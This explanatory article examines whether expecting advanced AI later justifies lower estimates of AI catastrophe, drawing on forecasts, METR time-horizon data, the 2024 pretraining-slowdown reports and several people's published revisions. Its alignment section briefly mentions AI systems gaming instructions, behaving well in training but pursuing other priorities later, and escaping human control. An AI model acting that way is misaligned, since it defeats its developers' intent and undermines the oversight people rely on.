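# Longer AI timelines as a reason for lower estimates of AI catastrophe

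## What a probability of AI catastrophe measures and where timelines enter

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence have estimated the probability that it will end in disaster for humanity, informally called p(doom). Some of them lowered their estimates after coming to expect advanced AI later than they once did. In its simplest form, their argument is that the delay gives people more time to prepare, which makes catastrophe less likely.

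McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that a delay gives humanity longer to work out how to make a very capable AI safe. Others took up this argument after press reports in late 2024 that ever larger AI models were bringing smaller gains. Those reports turned out to be a poor guide to later progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company heads, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and Todd himself, and found that nearly everyone except the company heads had expected slower progress than occurred.

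By November 2026, some forecasters were making the reverse argument, that shorter timelines mean more danger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They conclude that a pause in development has become urgent because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Both arguments raise the question of whether an arrival date should change a p(doom), and by how much.

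### What counts as doom, and by when

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Humans could lose control without going extinct. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better safeguards. He thinks most people could die as a result, which leaves open that they might survive.

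*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), instead uses "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. It uses "existential" for harm from which humanity can never recover its full potential, and AI catastrophe as defined above falls in that category. An AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people would not count as an AI catastrophe under that definition if the survivors could rebuild and still ran their own affairs.

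People who quote a p(doom) often don't specify any of this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), written for readers new to the term, describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control. Three published figures show how much the definitions vary.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier given a figure of about 10%, which McAleese uses as a baseline, but it covers the whole 21st century and any existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, whether or not humans go extinct. Hubinger therefore assigns at least as much probability to extinction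 within ten years as Ord assigns to a wider set of outcomes over a century. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without specifying a date or clearly defining the outcome.

A probability of AI catastrophe can measure three different things. Risk by a date is the probability that catastrophe happens before a stated year, and Hubinger and Ord each give an estimate of this kind. Risk at any time has no deadline, and Amodei's 25% is perhaps best read that way, though nobody can be sure. Risk given arrival is the probability of catastrophe if AGI (roughly, human-level AI) arrives in some stated period. Someone can believe that AGI would very probably be disastrous and still report a low risk by 2035 because they do not expect AGI by then.

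Ord's figure also accounts for the effort that people are likely to put into preventing the disaster. McAleese notes that the number would probably be far higher without that effort. So if an estimate already assumes that people will use the years before AGI well, extra years should lower it only to the extent that people achieve more than it assumes.

A p(doom) is the strength of a person's belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, not a measured frequency, because there are no past AGIs whose outcomes could be counted. Axios observes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A move from 12% to 10% may therefore mean very little, while one from 50% to 10% needs an explanation.

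### Why a timeline is a distribution

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a later level, at which AI is far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. People tend to quote a timeline as a single year, such as "AGI by 2040", but that year summarizes, or should summarize, a probability for every year and some probability that AI never reaches the level.

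The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a clear example. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts about a strictly defined AGI. The system had to be on the market, cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

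Multiplying these figures gives five outcomes, each with a probability of about 20%: AGI by 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, between 2065 and 2100, and "after 2100 or never". This calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to separate questions. It puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% rather than 50%, because the median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century.

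Timeline forecasts are also skewed, because the predicted event can't happen before today but could happen far in the future. The most likely year is therefore usually earlier than the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes an example from *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. The team kept the story in 2027 partly because that was still his most likely year, and either year was an honest summary of his forecast.

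The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, described a further effect of the lean in an exchange with a reader. When progress looks slow, forecasters may move their estimates later and also become less certain, because the remaining probability is spread over many more years. A person's median can therefore move several years later while the chance of AGI in the next two or three years hardly changes.

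Timelines can differ widely. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, while the institute's experts had put only about 20% on AGI by 2039. Different definitions do not explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project requires more ability, with a system that must beat top experts at virtually all tasks. Some of the gap may come from the six months between the forecasts, which brought new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The panel's short-range forecasts had also begun to look slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. By 8 May the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

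The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is reasonable for a forecast of what the technology could do, but a p(doom) also has to account for the possibility that development is deliberately slowed or paused.

Timelines also change often, and in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. About three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone who tied their p(doom) closely to these forecasts would have lowered it in December and raised it again by spring.

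### The speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A timeline to AGI estimates when takeoff begins, and takeoff speed describes how long it lasts. Suppose that in one scenario AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence twenty years later, while in another AGI arrives in 2045 and superintelligence a year later. The second scenario has the longer timeline to AGI, but superintelligence arrives in 2046 rather than 2050, and people have only one year of experience with human-level systems before it does.

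Surveyors have long asked about the two separately. In a 2014 survey that McAleese describes, experts gave a median estimate of 2040 for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Asked how long superintelligence would take after that, they gave a 10% chance that it would take at most two years and a 75% chance that it would take at most thirty. McAleese adds these intervals to 2040 and lists superintelligence as 10% likely by 2042 and 75% likely by 2070. Single-year timelines make this mistake easy. The sums are correct only if the human-level machine arrives in exactly 2040, and the experts thought it as likely as not to come later.

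Takeoff affects the danger from AI as well as the timeline. Grey and Segerie expect that, depending on how takeoff goes, the world might pass through a long period of serious but recoverable risks or suddenly face existential ones. A forecast of later AGI is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment

The reports of late 2024 were about pretraining, which is the first stage of making a language model and has usually been the largest. Language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and it picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning in the process. For years, developers could fairly dependably improve their models by using more data and computing power in this stage.

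In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, receives a reward for a good answer or action, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. This is the basis of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reward strongly influences how the model behaves. Grey and Segerie recount that OpenAI researchers training GPT-2, an early model, accidentally flipped a plus to a minus in the reward before going to bed. By the time they noticed, training had finished, and they had a fluent model optimised to be as offensive as possible.

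Todd counts four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, the computing power a model uses while answering, and the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. All four were still contributing in October 2026. Evidence that pretraining is slowing is therefore not enough to show that AGI will come later.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The flipped sign was a mistake, but alignment researchers worry more about failures that happen without one. A system may score well by following the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose, or it may behave well in training and show other priorities once it is capable enough to act on them. Developers can usually notice such a fault in a chatbot and retrain it, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligence. Hubinger said in the September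 post that Axios quoted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and the lack of a plan is the main reason people in this debate want more time.

### Three ways in which later arrival can lower an estimate

One way timelines affect an estimate is through its deadline. If Hubinger came to expect superintelligence in 2045 instead of 2030, most of the danger would fall outside the ten years the estimate covers, and the figure would drop even if superintelligence were just as dangerous as before. The same delay would lower Ord's figure much less, because it covers the rest of the century, and an estimate with no deadline would not change for this reason.

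Another possibility is that nobody ever builds the AI. The last fifth of the expert panel's forecast could include this outcome, and a person whose timeline lengthens may also come to think it more likely, perhaps because the obstacles look harder or because governments have more time to ban the AI. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed a ban on superintelligence in the United States. A greater chance that the AI is never built lowers the risk of catastrophe at any time, not just before a deadline.

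The remaining way is safer arrival, in which the AI arrives later and the added years have made its arrival less dangerous. This is the only one of the three that relies on the simple argument's "more time to prepare." It is also the most demanding, because delay alone doesn't reduce the danger. People have to spend the added years on alignment research, or on laws and institutions able to restrain developers, and their work has to suit the systems that eventually arrive.

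## The 2024 reports of diminishing returns and what followed

Longer timelines give people more years to work on safety only if AGI really is coming later. In November 2024 many people concluded that it was, after The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of one another that the leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. The journalists seem to have been right about those runs, but the conclusion about AGI was much less well supported. By the end of 2026 the best-known forecasters who had pushed their dates back had moved them forward again, some to earlier dates than they had originally given.

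### What the companies ran into

The Information's story was about Orion, the model that OpenAI hoped would succeed GPT-4. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better with language but did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming, and it looked likely to cost more to run.

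Two people familiar with the project told Bloomberg much the same, in an article that TechCentral republished. OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September, and the model had then fallen short on types of coding questions it had not been trained on. Three people told Bloomberg that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, that improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. The company had removed the promise that the model was "coming soon" from parts of its website, a change that a spokesman attributed to marketing.

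Most of these sources were anonymous. One exception was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of making models bigger, who had since left to start Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He also said that scaling the right thing now mattered more than ever, which suggests he didn't think AI had stopped improving.

The reports are limited evidence because they relied on people inside the companies who were comparing unfinished models with their employers' hopes and who shared few test scores. OpenAI was still putting Orion through post-training, months of further work that includes learning from human feedback. It released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

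The Decoder added an argument that did not depend on insiders. Freely downloadable models had been catching up with expensive proprietary ones for 18 months, and scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, had converged. The Decoder argued that the big companies would have stayed ahead if they could still turn money into better models. That may be true, but an exam has a maximum score, so good models will have similar scores near the top whether or not they are still improving at harder tasks.

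### Scarce data, rising costs and the companies' replies

Both outlets gave a shortage of good training text as a leading cause. Companies had already used most of what was publicly available, and Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to learn from. OpenAI set up a "Foundations Team" to deal with the shortage and trained Orion partly on synthetic data, in this case material produced by its earlier models. An OpenAI employee told The Information that the new model might therefore resemble the old ones. Lila Tretikov, head of AI strategy at the investment firm New Enterprise Associates, told Bloomberg that companies could generate plenty of data but struggled to get distinctive, high-quality data without human guidance.

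The other cause was cost. AI companies had relied on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power, data and size that go into it. These laws include diminishing returns, because a company has to multiply its inputs to get each further gain. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to a capability score. If $100 million buys one such gain, the next costs $1 billion. Dario Amodei already expected the cost of a leading model to rise from about $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in the years ahead. The news in November 2024 was that the gains had fallen short even of what companies expected for the money.

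On a podcast released that month, Amodei called the scaling laws empirical regularities rather than laws of the universe, and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would. He conceded that companies could run out of data but expected them to find a way round the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the path to AGI was clear and required creative use of existing models.

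OpenAI's more concrete reply was o1, a reasoning model it had recently released in preview. A company can improve such a model's answers by using more computation when it responds, without changing its pretraining. Noam Brown, who helped create o1, called this a "new dimension for scaling." OpenAI announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024 and released it the following April.

### From weaker pretraining to later AGI

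The coverage conflated diminishing returns from pretraining alone with slower progress in AI as a whole. The Decoder's writer began by saying that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling, although The Information's evidence was about a disappointing pretrained model. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit" and that different training approaches might be necessary. Companies were already trying one such approach with reasoning models.

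A slowdown in pretraining delays AGI only if it slows AI progress as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining supplies half of each year's progress, and reinforcement learning and everything else supply the other half. If pretraining's contribution halves and nothing else changes, AI improves at three quarters of its old pace, and a milestone that was four years away becomes five years and four months away. But if the contribution from the other sources grows by half, the overall pace doesn't change and the milestone isn't delayed.

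Something like this seems to have happened, with the other sources more than making up the loss. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days. They doubled about every 185 days in 2024, the year of the Orion reports, and about every 135 days in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt warned that the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when o3 came out, with more ordinary progress afterwards. Even so, these figures show no slowdown.

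Even if pretraining had stopped improving, AGI might still arrive on schedule. Existing pretrained models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into capable AI researchers, which could then look for a successor to pretraining. Whether that successor would be safe is a separate question. If pretraining only has to reach a certain level, a plateau above that level would make little difference to the timeline.

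The objection is a good one, but it assumes that reinforcement learning can provide the remaining progress without a better pretrained model. Greenblatt thought returns from reinforcement learning might shrink if the pretrained model stayed the same, and in August 2025 companies had not been scaling up reinforcement learning for long enough for anyone to be confident. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, raised the related possibility that some new training methods work only on very large runs. Human and AI researchers would then find fewer of these methods if training runs stopped growing.

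So it matters whether pretraining had stalled, and the best evidence in 2025 was mixed. Greenblatt noted that pretraining appeared to be yielding less than it had before, and suspected that GPT-5 was not built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors. If so, OpenAI probably thought the same money would achieve more if spent on reinforcement learning. But a company can make that choice while pretraining still works.

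By 2026 a complete stall looked unlikely. In October, Todd counted pretraining among the drivers still contributing. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That is only one ability, but the finding is hard to explain if better pretraining had stopped making models more capable. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang", apparently a backlog of gains that companies had yet to exploit, as a reason progress in 2026 might run above trend.

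### The longer timelines of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it underwhelming. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research and development at about 25% by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

He made these cuts even though he thought progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate. He had taken seriously the possibility of an even faster burst, in which companies would invest heavily in reinforcement learning and reach time horizons of eight hours by that summer. The burst did not come, despite much larger training runs, so the scenarios that depended on it became less likely.

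Extrapolating from the trend, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI that could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time was about four years away. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require time horizons to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He expected it to take substantially more than another year after that to automate research engineering, the work of building and running experiments, and perhaps three to eighteen months more to automate the rest of AI research. Together, these estimates make full automation by 2029 unlikely.

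The revision was also smaller than it looks from the headline number. Greenblatt lowered his probability for the years before 2029 by ten percentage points, but he moved only five of those points beyond 2033. The other five went to the four years in between, raising his probability for that period from 25% to 30%. He also saw an argument for raising the 2033 figure, since a year of steady, fast progress made the trend look more dependable, but he didn't think it outweighed the missing burst.

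Daniel Kokotajlo's revised timeline reached a much larger audience, but in an inaccurate form. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project later recorded his median for autonomous coding as late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as early 2032.

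The most likely explanation is that reporters mistook the output of the group's public forecasting model for Kokotajlo's own opinion. The model's website had used Lifland's settings by default. In January 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a correction of common misunderstandings about their forecasts. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the site now starts with Kokotajlo's settings to reduce public confusion. The newspaper's headline writer had also turned a later date for automated coding into a later date for the destruction of humanity, though the forecasters had given no date for the latter and no one had argued that the first delay implied the second.

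Other people besides Kokotajlo and Lifland also lengthened their timelines in 2025. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told the same newspaper that many had done so over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. He also pointed to the "enormous inertia in the real world", which is a stronger reason to expect slow adoption of AI than to expect slow progress inside the companies that build it.

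### The pace of progress in 2026

The longer timelines began to look wrong early in 2026. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative by early March, because METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. She did not take the exact figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

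In April the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Alongside Kokotajlo's move to mid-2028, Lifland moved his median for an automated coder (the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code) from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had thought that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimates four months and Lifland four and a half. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also lowered the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one.

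Greenblatt's comment on the AI Futures Project's April update appears to be his most recent public statement of his timelines. He first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland, with a slightly earlier date for the automated coder and a later one for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Another reader said these timelines sounded shorter than the ones he held at the start of 2025. If that is right, he had fully reversed his post-GPT-5 revision in about eight months. Greenblatt added that his views were not very stable.

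There was a reasonable argument that the fast pace would not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributed the difference to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while that spending is small. Once that spending takes up a sizable share of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post therefore forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

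That had not happened by late November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest review of public models, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The best models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time of about 110 days is far closer to the 96 days that Greenblatt had thought unlikely than to the 170 he expected. If that rate had held from the day of his post, models would be able to do his month-long tasks in about March 2028 instead of August 2029.

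Other measures gave similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of five points would take more than four months.

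The acceleration may be narrower than these scores make it look. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The paper found no such speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools, though there was too little early data to be sure. This is a serious limitation for forecasting when AI will run a hospital, but it matters less for forecasting automated AI research, much of which is programming. Research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running, is harder to check. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which one model, Opus 5, matched human experts even on research taste, but only for questions with verifiable answers.

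### The November revisions

The biggest change in forecasts came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluators concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. They saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

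This is roughly what we would expect if pretrained models had passed the level at which further training can automate research. But pretraining had also kept improving, so this isn't a clean test. Outsiders also can't verify much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project reacted within a week. In August its forecasters had changed their dates only slightly. Kokotajlo estimated then that AI was making coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to coding about twenty times as fast. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from one times the original speed to nineteen times, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives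 a date in spring 2028.

By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's assessment that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Before 10 November, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

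They reached that date by several routes. If the recent pace continues without further acceleration, they expect such a system by the end of 2027. An extrapolation from what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on evidence from one company over a short period. The forecasters also admitted that they had published quickly and could not confidently explain why their model had been so wrong. After an error that large, the model's forecast for the following year doesn't deserve much trust, and it could be too early or too late.

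Others changed their views less. Davidson now thought it much more likely that AI research would soon be automated, but only moderately more likely that a runaway acceleration would follow. He thought the doubling of Anthropic's pace ruled out the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI researchers back, but that the shortage could still slow them later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He was irritated that people had changed their minds only after an outside report, when OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months.

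The most detailed dissent came from the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their staff use AI. Judging by benchmarks, the best models at the start of September should have been able to complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80% reliability. The companies' data work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Part of the gap arises because the companies were not all using the best model. When Naam compared the same models, the benchmark estimate was still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

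Naam argues that benchmark designers have to choose tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Critics replied that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The second reply has some force, because no model will reach 80% if many of the requests are impossible. But it would take a great many impossible requests to account for a factor of 33, and Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that a 27-hour time horizon means AI can take over 27 hours of a researcher's job. They are weaker evidence for the slowdown that people inferred in 2024, because by Naam's own account OpenAI's internal time horizon was still growing between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

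## Who lowered their estimates and what they said

There is little public record of people lowering their p(doom) because of longer timelines. It consists mostly of forum comments, one post written in about half an hour, and interviews in which people discussed their timelines without giving a probability. Very few people gave a probability both before and after the change, and those who cited timelines usually gave other reasons too. People who seem to be making the same argument drew quite different conclusions from longer timelines.

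### A slower approach to dangerous AI

In November 2024, the same month as the Orion reports, members of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, discussed what had lowered their p(doom). Seth Herd, a former cognitive neuroscientist who now works on alignment, said the rumours about large training runs had lowered his. He wrote that more time to prepare for AGI improves humanity's odds.

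Herd was making the simple argument, but he qualified it almost at once. He did not expect a long delay, and his growing confidence in building AI whose central goal is to follow instructions mattered more to him. Such a system would accept correction, so people could fix some of their mistakes in aligning it.

Another member replied that the rumours might be false or unimportant, and that nobody would have real evidence about large training runs until 2026 or 2027. Herd thought the rumours were more likely true than not, partly because they fitted his theory of why language models work. He thought the models mostly learn to copy human intelligence from human text, so surpassing the human level should be harder than reaching it.

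Herd's main reason for hope was a slower takeoff. He still expected AI agents of nearly human ability within one or two years, but he thought there would be a longer gap between those agents and an AGI capable of taking over. During that time, people would see autonomous systems at work and begin to take the danger seriously. He predicted ten times as much useful work on policy and alignment once there was compelling evidence of what dangerous AI would look like, and concluded that how quickly AGI approaches matters more than when it arrives. Someone who only moves their date for AGI from 2030 to 2035 can't use this argument, because the gap between near-human agents and an AGI capable of taking over could be just as short.

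Herd did not say how far his estimate fell. In December 2024 his forum profile listed it as "in the 50% range". He called the question too complex to settle and thought that anyone with a very high or very low figure was overconfident. The rumours could hardly have moved such an estimate much. If, for example, they had raised his probability of a real slowdown from 20% to 60%, and he thought a slowdown would cut the risk by ten percentage points, his p(doom) should have fallen by four points, which is too small a change to show in a figure as approximate as "the 50% range".

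His forecast has had a mixed record since. The near-human agents now look roughly on schedule, but METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, so that measure does not show the slower approach he hoped for. By his own reasoning, this should have reversed at least part of the reduction in his estimate. It would not affect the part that came from instruction-following, which he considered larger.

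### Hope that AGI is a long way off

Another participant in the same discussion kept a private set of tasks meant to test general reasoning, and language models had not improved on them. They had therefore already been ready to lower their p(doom) slightly, even if models kept improving by the usual measures. They also welcomed the signs that scaling was failing, though they admitted they hadn't looked into them much. Their added optimism was "just about very long timelines," not about alignment working anytime soon.

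The same news encouraged both Herd and this participant, but Herd hoped that people would handle AGI better, while the other participant mainly hoped that it would not come for a very long time. A long delay would lower the risk of a catastrophe by a given date. It would lower the risk of one ever happening only if "very long" includes a real chance of never, or if people solve the alignment problem during the wait. The participant did not say which of these they had in mind.

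Thane Ruthenis took a similar view in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). Ruthenis expected pretraining to keep producing gains, but not the gains needed for AGI, and thought no other known way of improving AI would be enough either. Several recent releases, including GPT-4.5 (formerly Orion), had fitted this expectation. Ruthenis called this a "fairly optimistic" view of where AI was heading, and for someone who fears AGI it is. But it is a forecast of AI capabilities, and a lower p(doom) would need a further argument. If a new method eventually replaces the known ones, the resulting AI might be harder to align than a language model.

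Beliefs about timelines can change quickly when the evidence does. One AI researcher had bet against Daniel Kokotajlo on how quickly AI models would become able to complete longer tasks. The researcher conceded early in 2026, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought very short timelines more likely than not. The researcher gave no p(doom) but shifted towards research that would pay off sooner and a career with more influence over the near future. The researcher also said that both of them had hoped Kokotajlo would lose the bet.

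### Nathan Young's fall from 5% to 1%

Nathan Young published the best-known revision that gives both an old and a new estimate. In September 2025 he wrote that he was less worried about AI than a couple of years before, and that his p(doom) had fallen from about 5% to about 1%. He called these figures "vibes", said he had written the post in about 30 minutes, and warned that he might be very wrong. He still thought AI was probably a very serious issue and should be studied, but he didn't think it necessarily had to be slowed down in the next two years.

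Young sorted his reasons into two lists, one about the risk that AI poses to any civilisation like ours and one about the particular situation since about 2015. Later timelines came first on the second list. The consensus date for AGI seemed to him to be getting later, which gave governments a better chance to regulate AI before it made up half the economy.

Four other considerations also pointed towards less risk:

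- People have often predicted the end of humanity and been wrong.
- Revenue from AI was spreading across many companies, so no single company looked likely to escape government control.
- The same spread made it harder for any one company to justify the enormous cost of training more powerful models.
- The public was coming to dislike AI and might support restrictions on it.

He also listed three considerations that pointed towards more risk. Humanity may get only one attempt at AGI, the world had become less stable, and competition with China could push the United States to build faster. He was undecided about three others, including how much time there would be to get AI right. He and a colleague had earlier combined several published timelines, which gave a median AGI date of 2030 and a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2045. He counted about six years of serious AI development before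 the median date and thought 20 would be better.

One reader replied that it was not clear why all these considerations together should lower the figure from 5% to 1%. The objection was fair, because this is a fivefold reduction in the risk and Young did not say how much any of the considerations contributed to it. If the five encouraging ones had contributed equally, and nothing had raised the risk, each would have had to cut it by more than a quarter.

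The two lists make the fall even harder to explain. Young thought the general risk to civilisations mattered much more than the recent situation, unless that general risk was near 50%. But four of the five encouraging considerations, including later timelines, were on the list about the recent situation. The fifth, that people have long predicted humanity's end, was as true in 2023 as in 2025, so it could justify a low estimate but could not by itself explain why the estimate had changed.

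A second reader wrote that it was fair to say people expected AGI later than they had at the beginning of 2025, but not later than they had in 2023. Young was comparing his p(doom) with its level a couple of years earlier. If the reader was right about 2023, timelines were a reason for a small reduction since early 2025, but not for any reduction over the period Young described.

The same reader thought Young had left out the shrinking time for alignment research. Models had turned out less misaligned than many people on the forum had predicted, but researchers had made little progress on the misalignment that remained. That is bad news if someone making an estimate in 2023 expected more progress over the next two years. Even if that person now expects AGI a year later than before, their p(doom) could reasonably stay the same or rise.

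Other readers thought the post had missed the main issue, which was how hard it is to control systems much smarter than people. They argued that if this is very hard, the number of companies sharing the revenue makes little difference. Young replied that he expected governments to stand between many AI actors and prevent any one of them from controlling everything. One critic answered that if AI systems ran nearly all the world's companies and governments, humans would have lost control whether there was one system or forty billion. The two may therefore have disagreed about what counts as doom as well as how likely it is, and Young's 99% may have included outcomes that his critic would call catastrophes.

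Young objected to readers downvoting the post, saying that people will voice less disagreement on forums that punish anyone for listing their considerations openly. That is a fair defence of publishing the list, but it doesn't make the list a good explanation of a fivefold fall.

### Relief without a lower estimate

Garrison Lovely's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025) introduces interviews that *MIT Technology Review* published that December. Lovely spoke to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, after GPT-5's poor reception had encouraged talk of an AI bubble. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. If longer timelines routinely led people to lower their p(doom), it would probably show up in these interviews.

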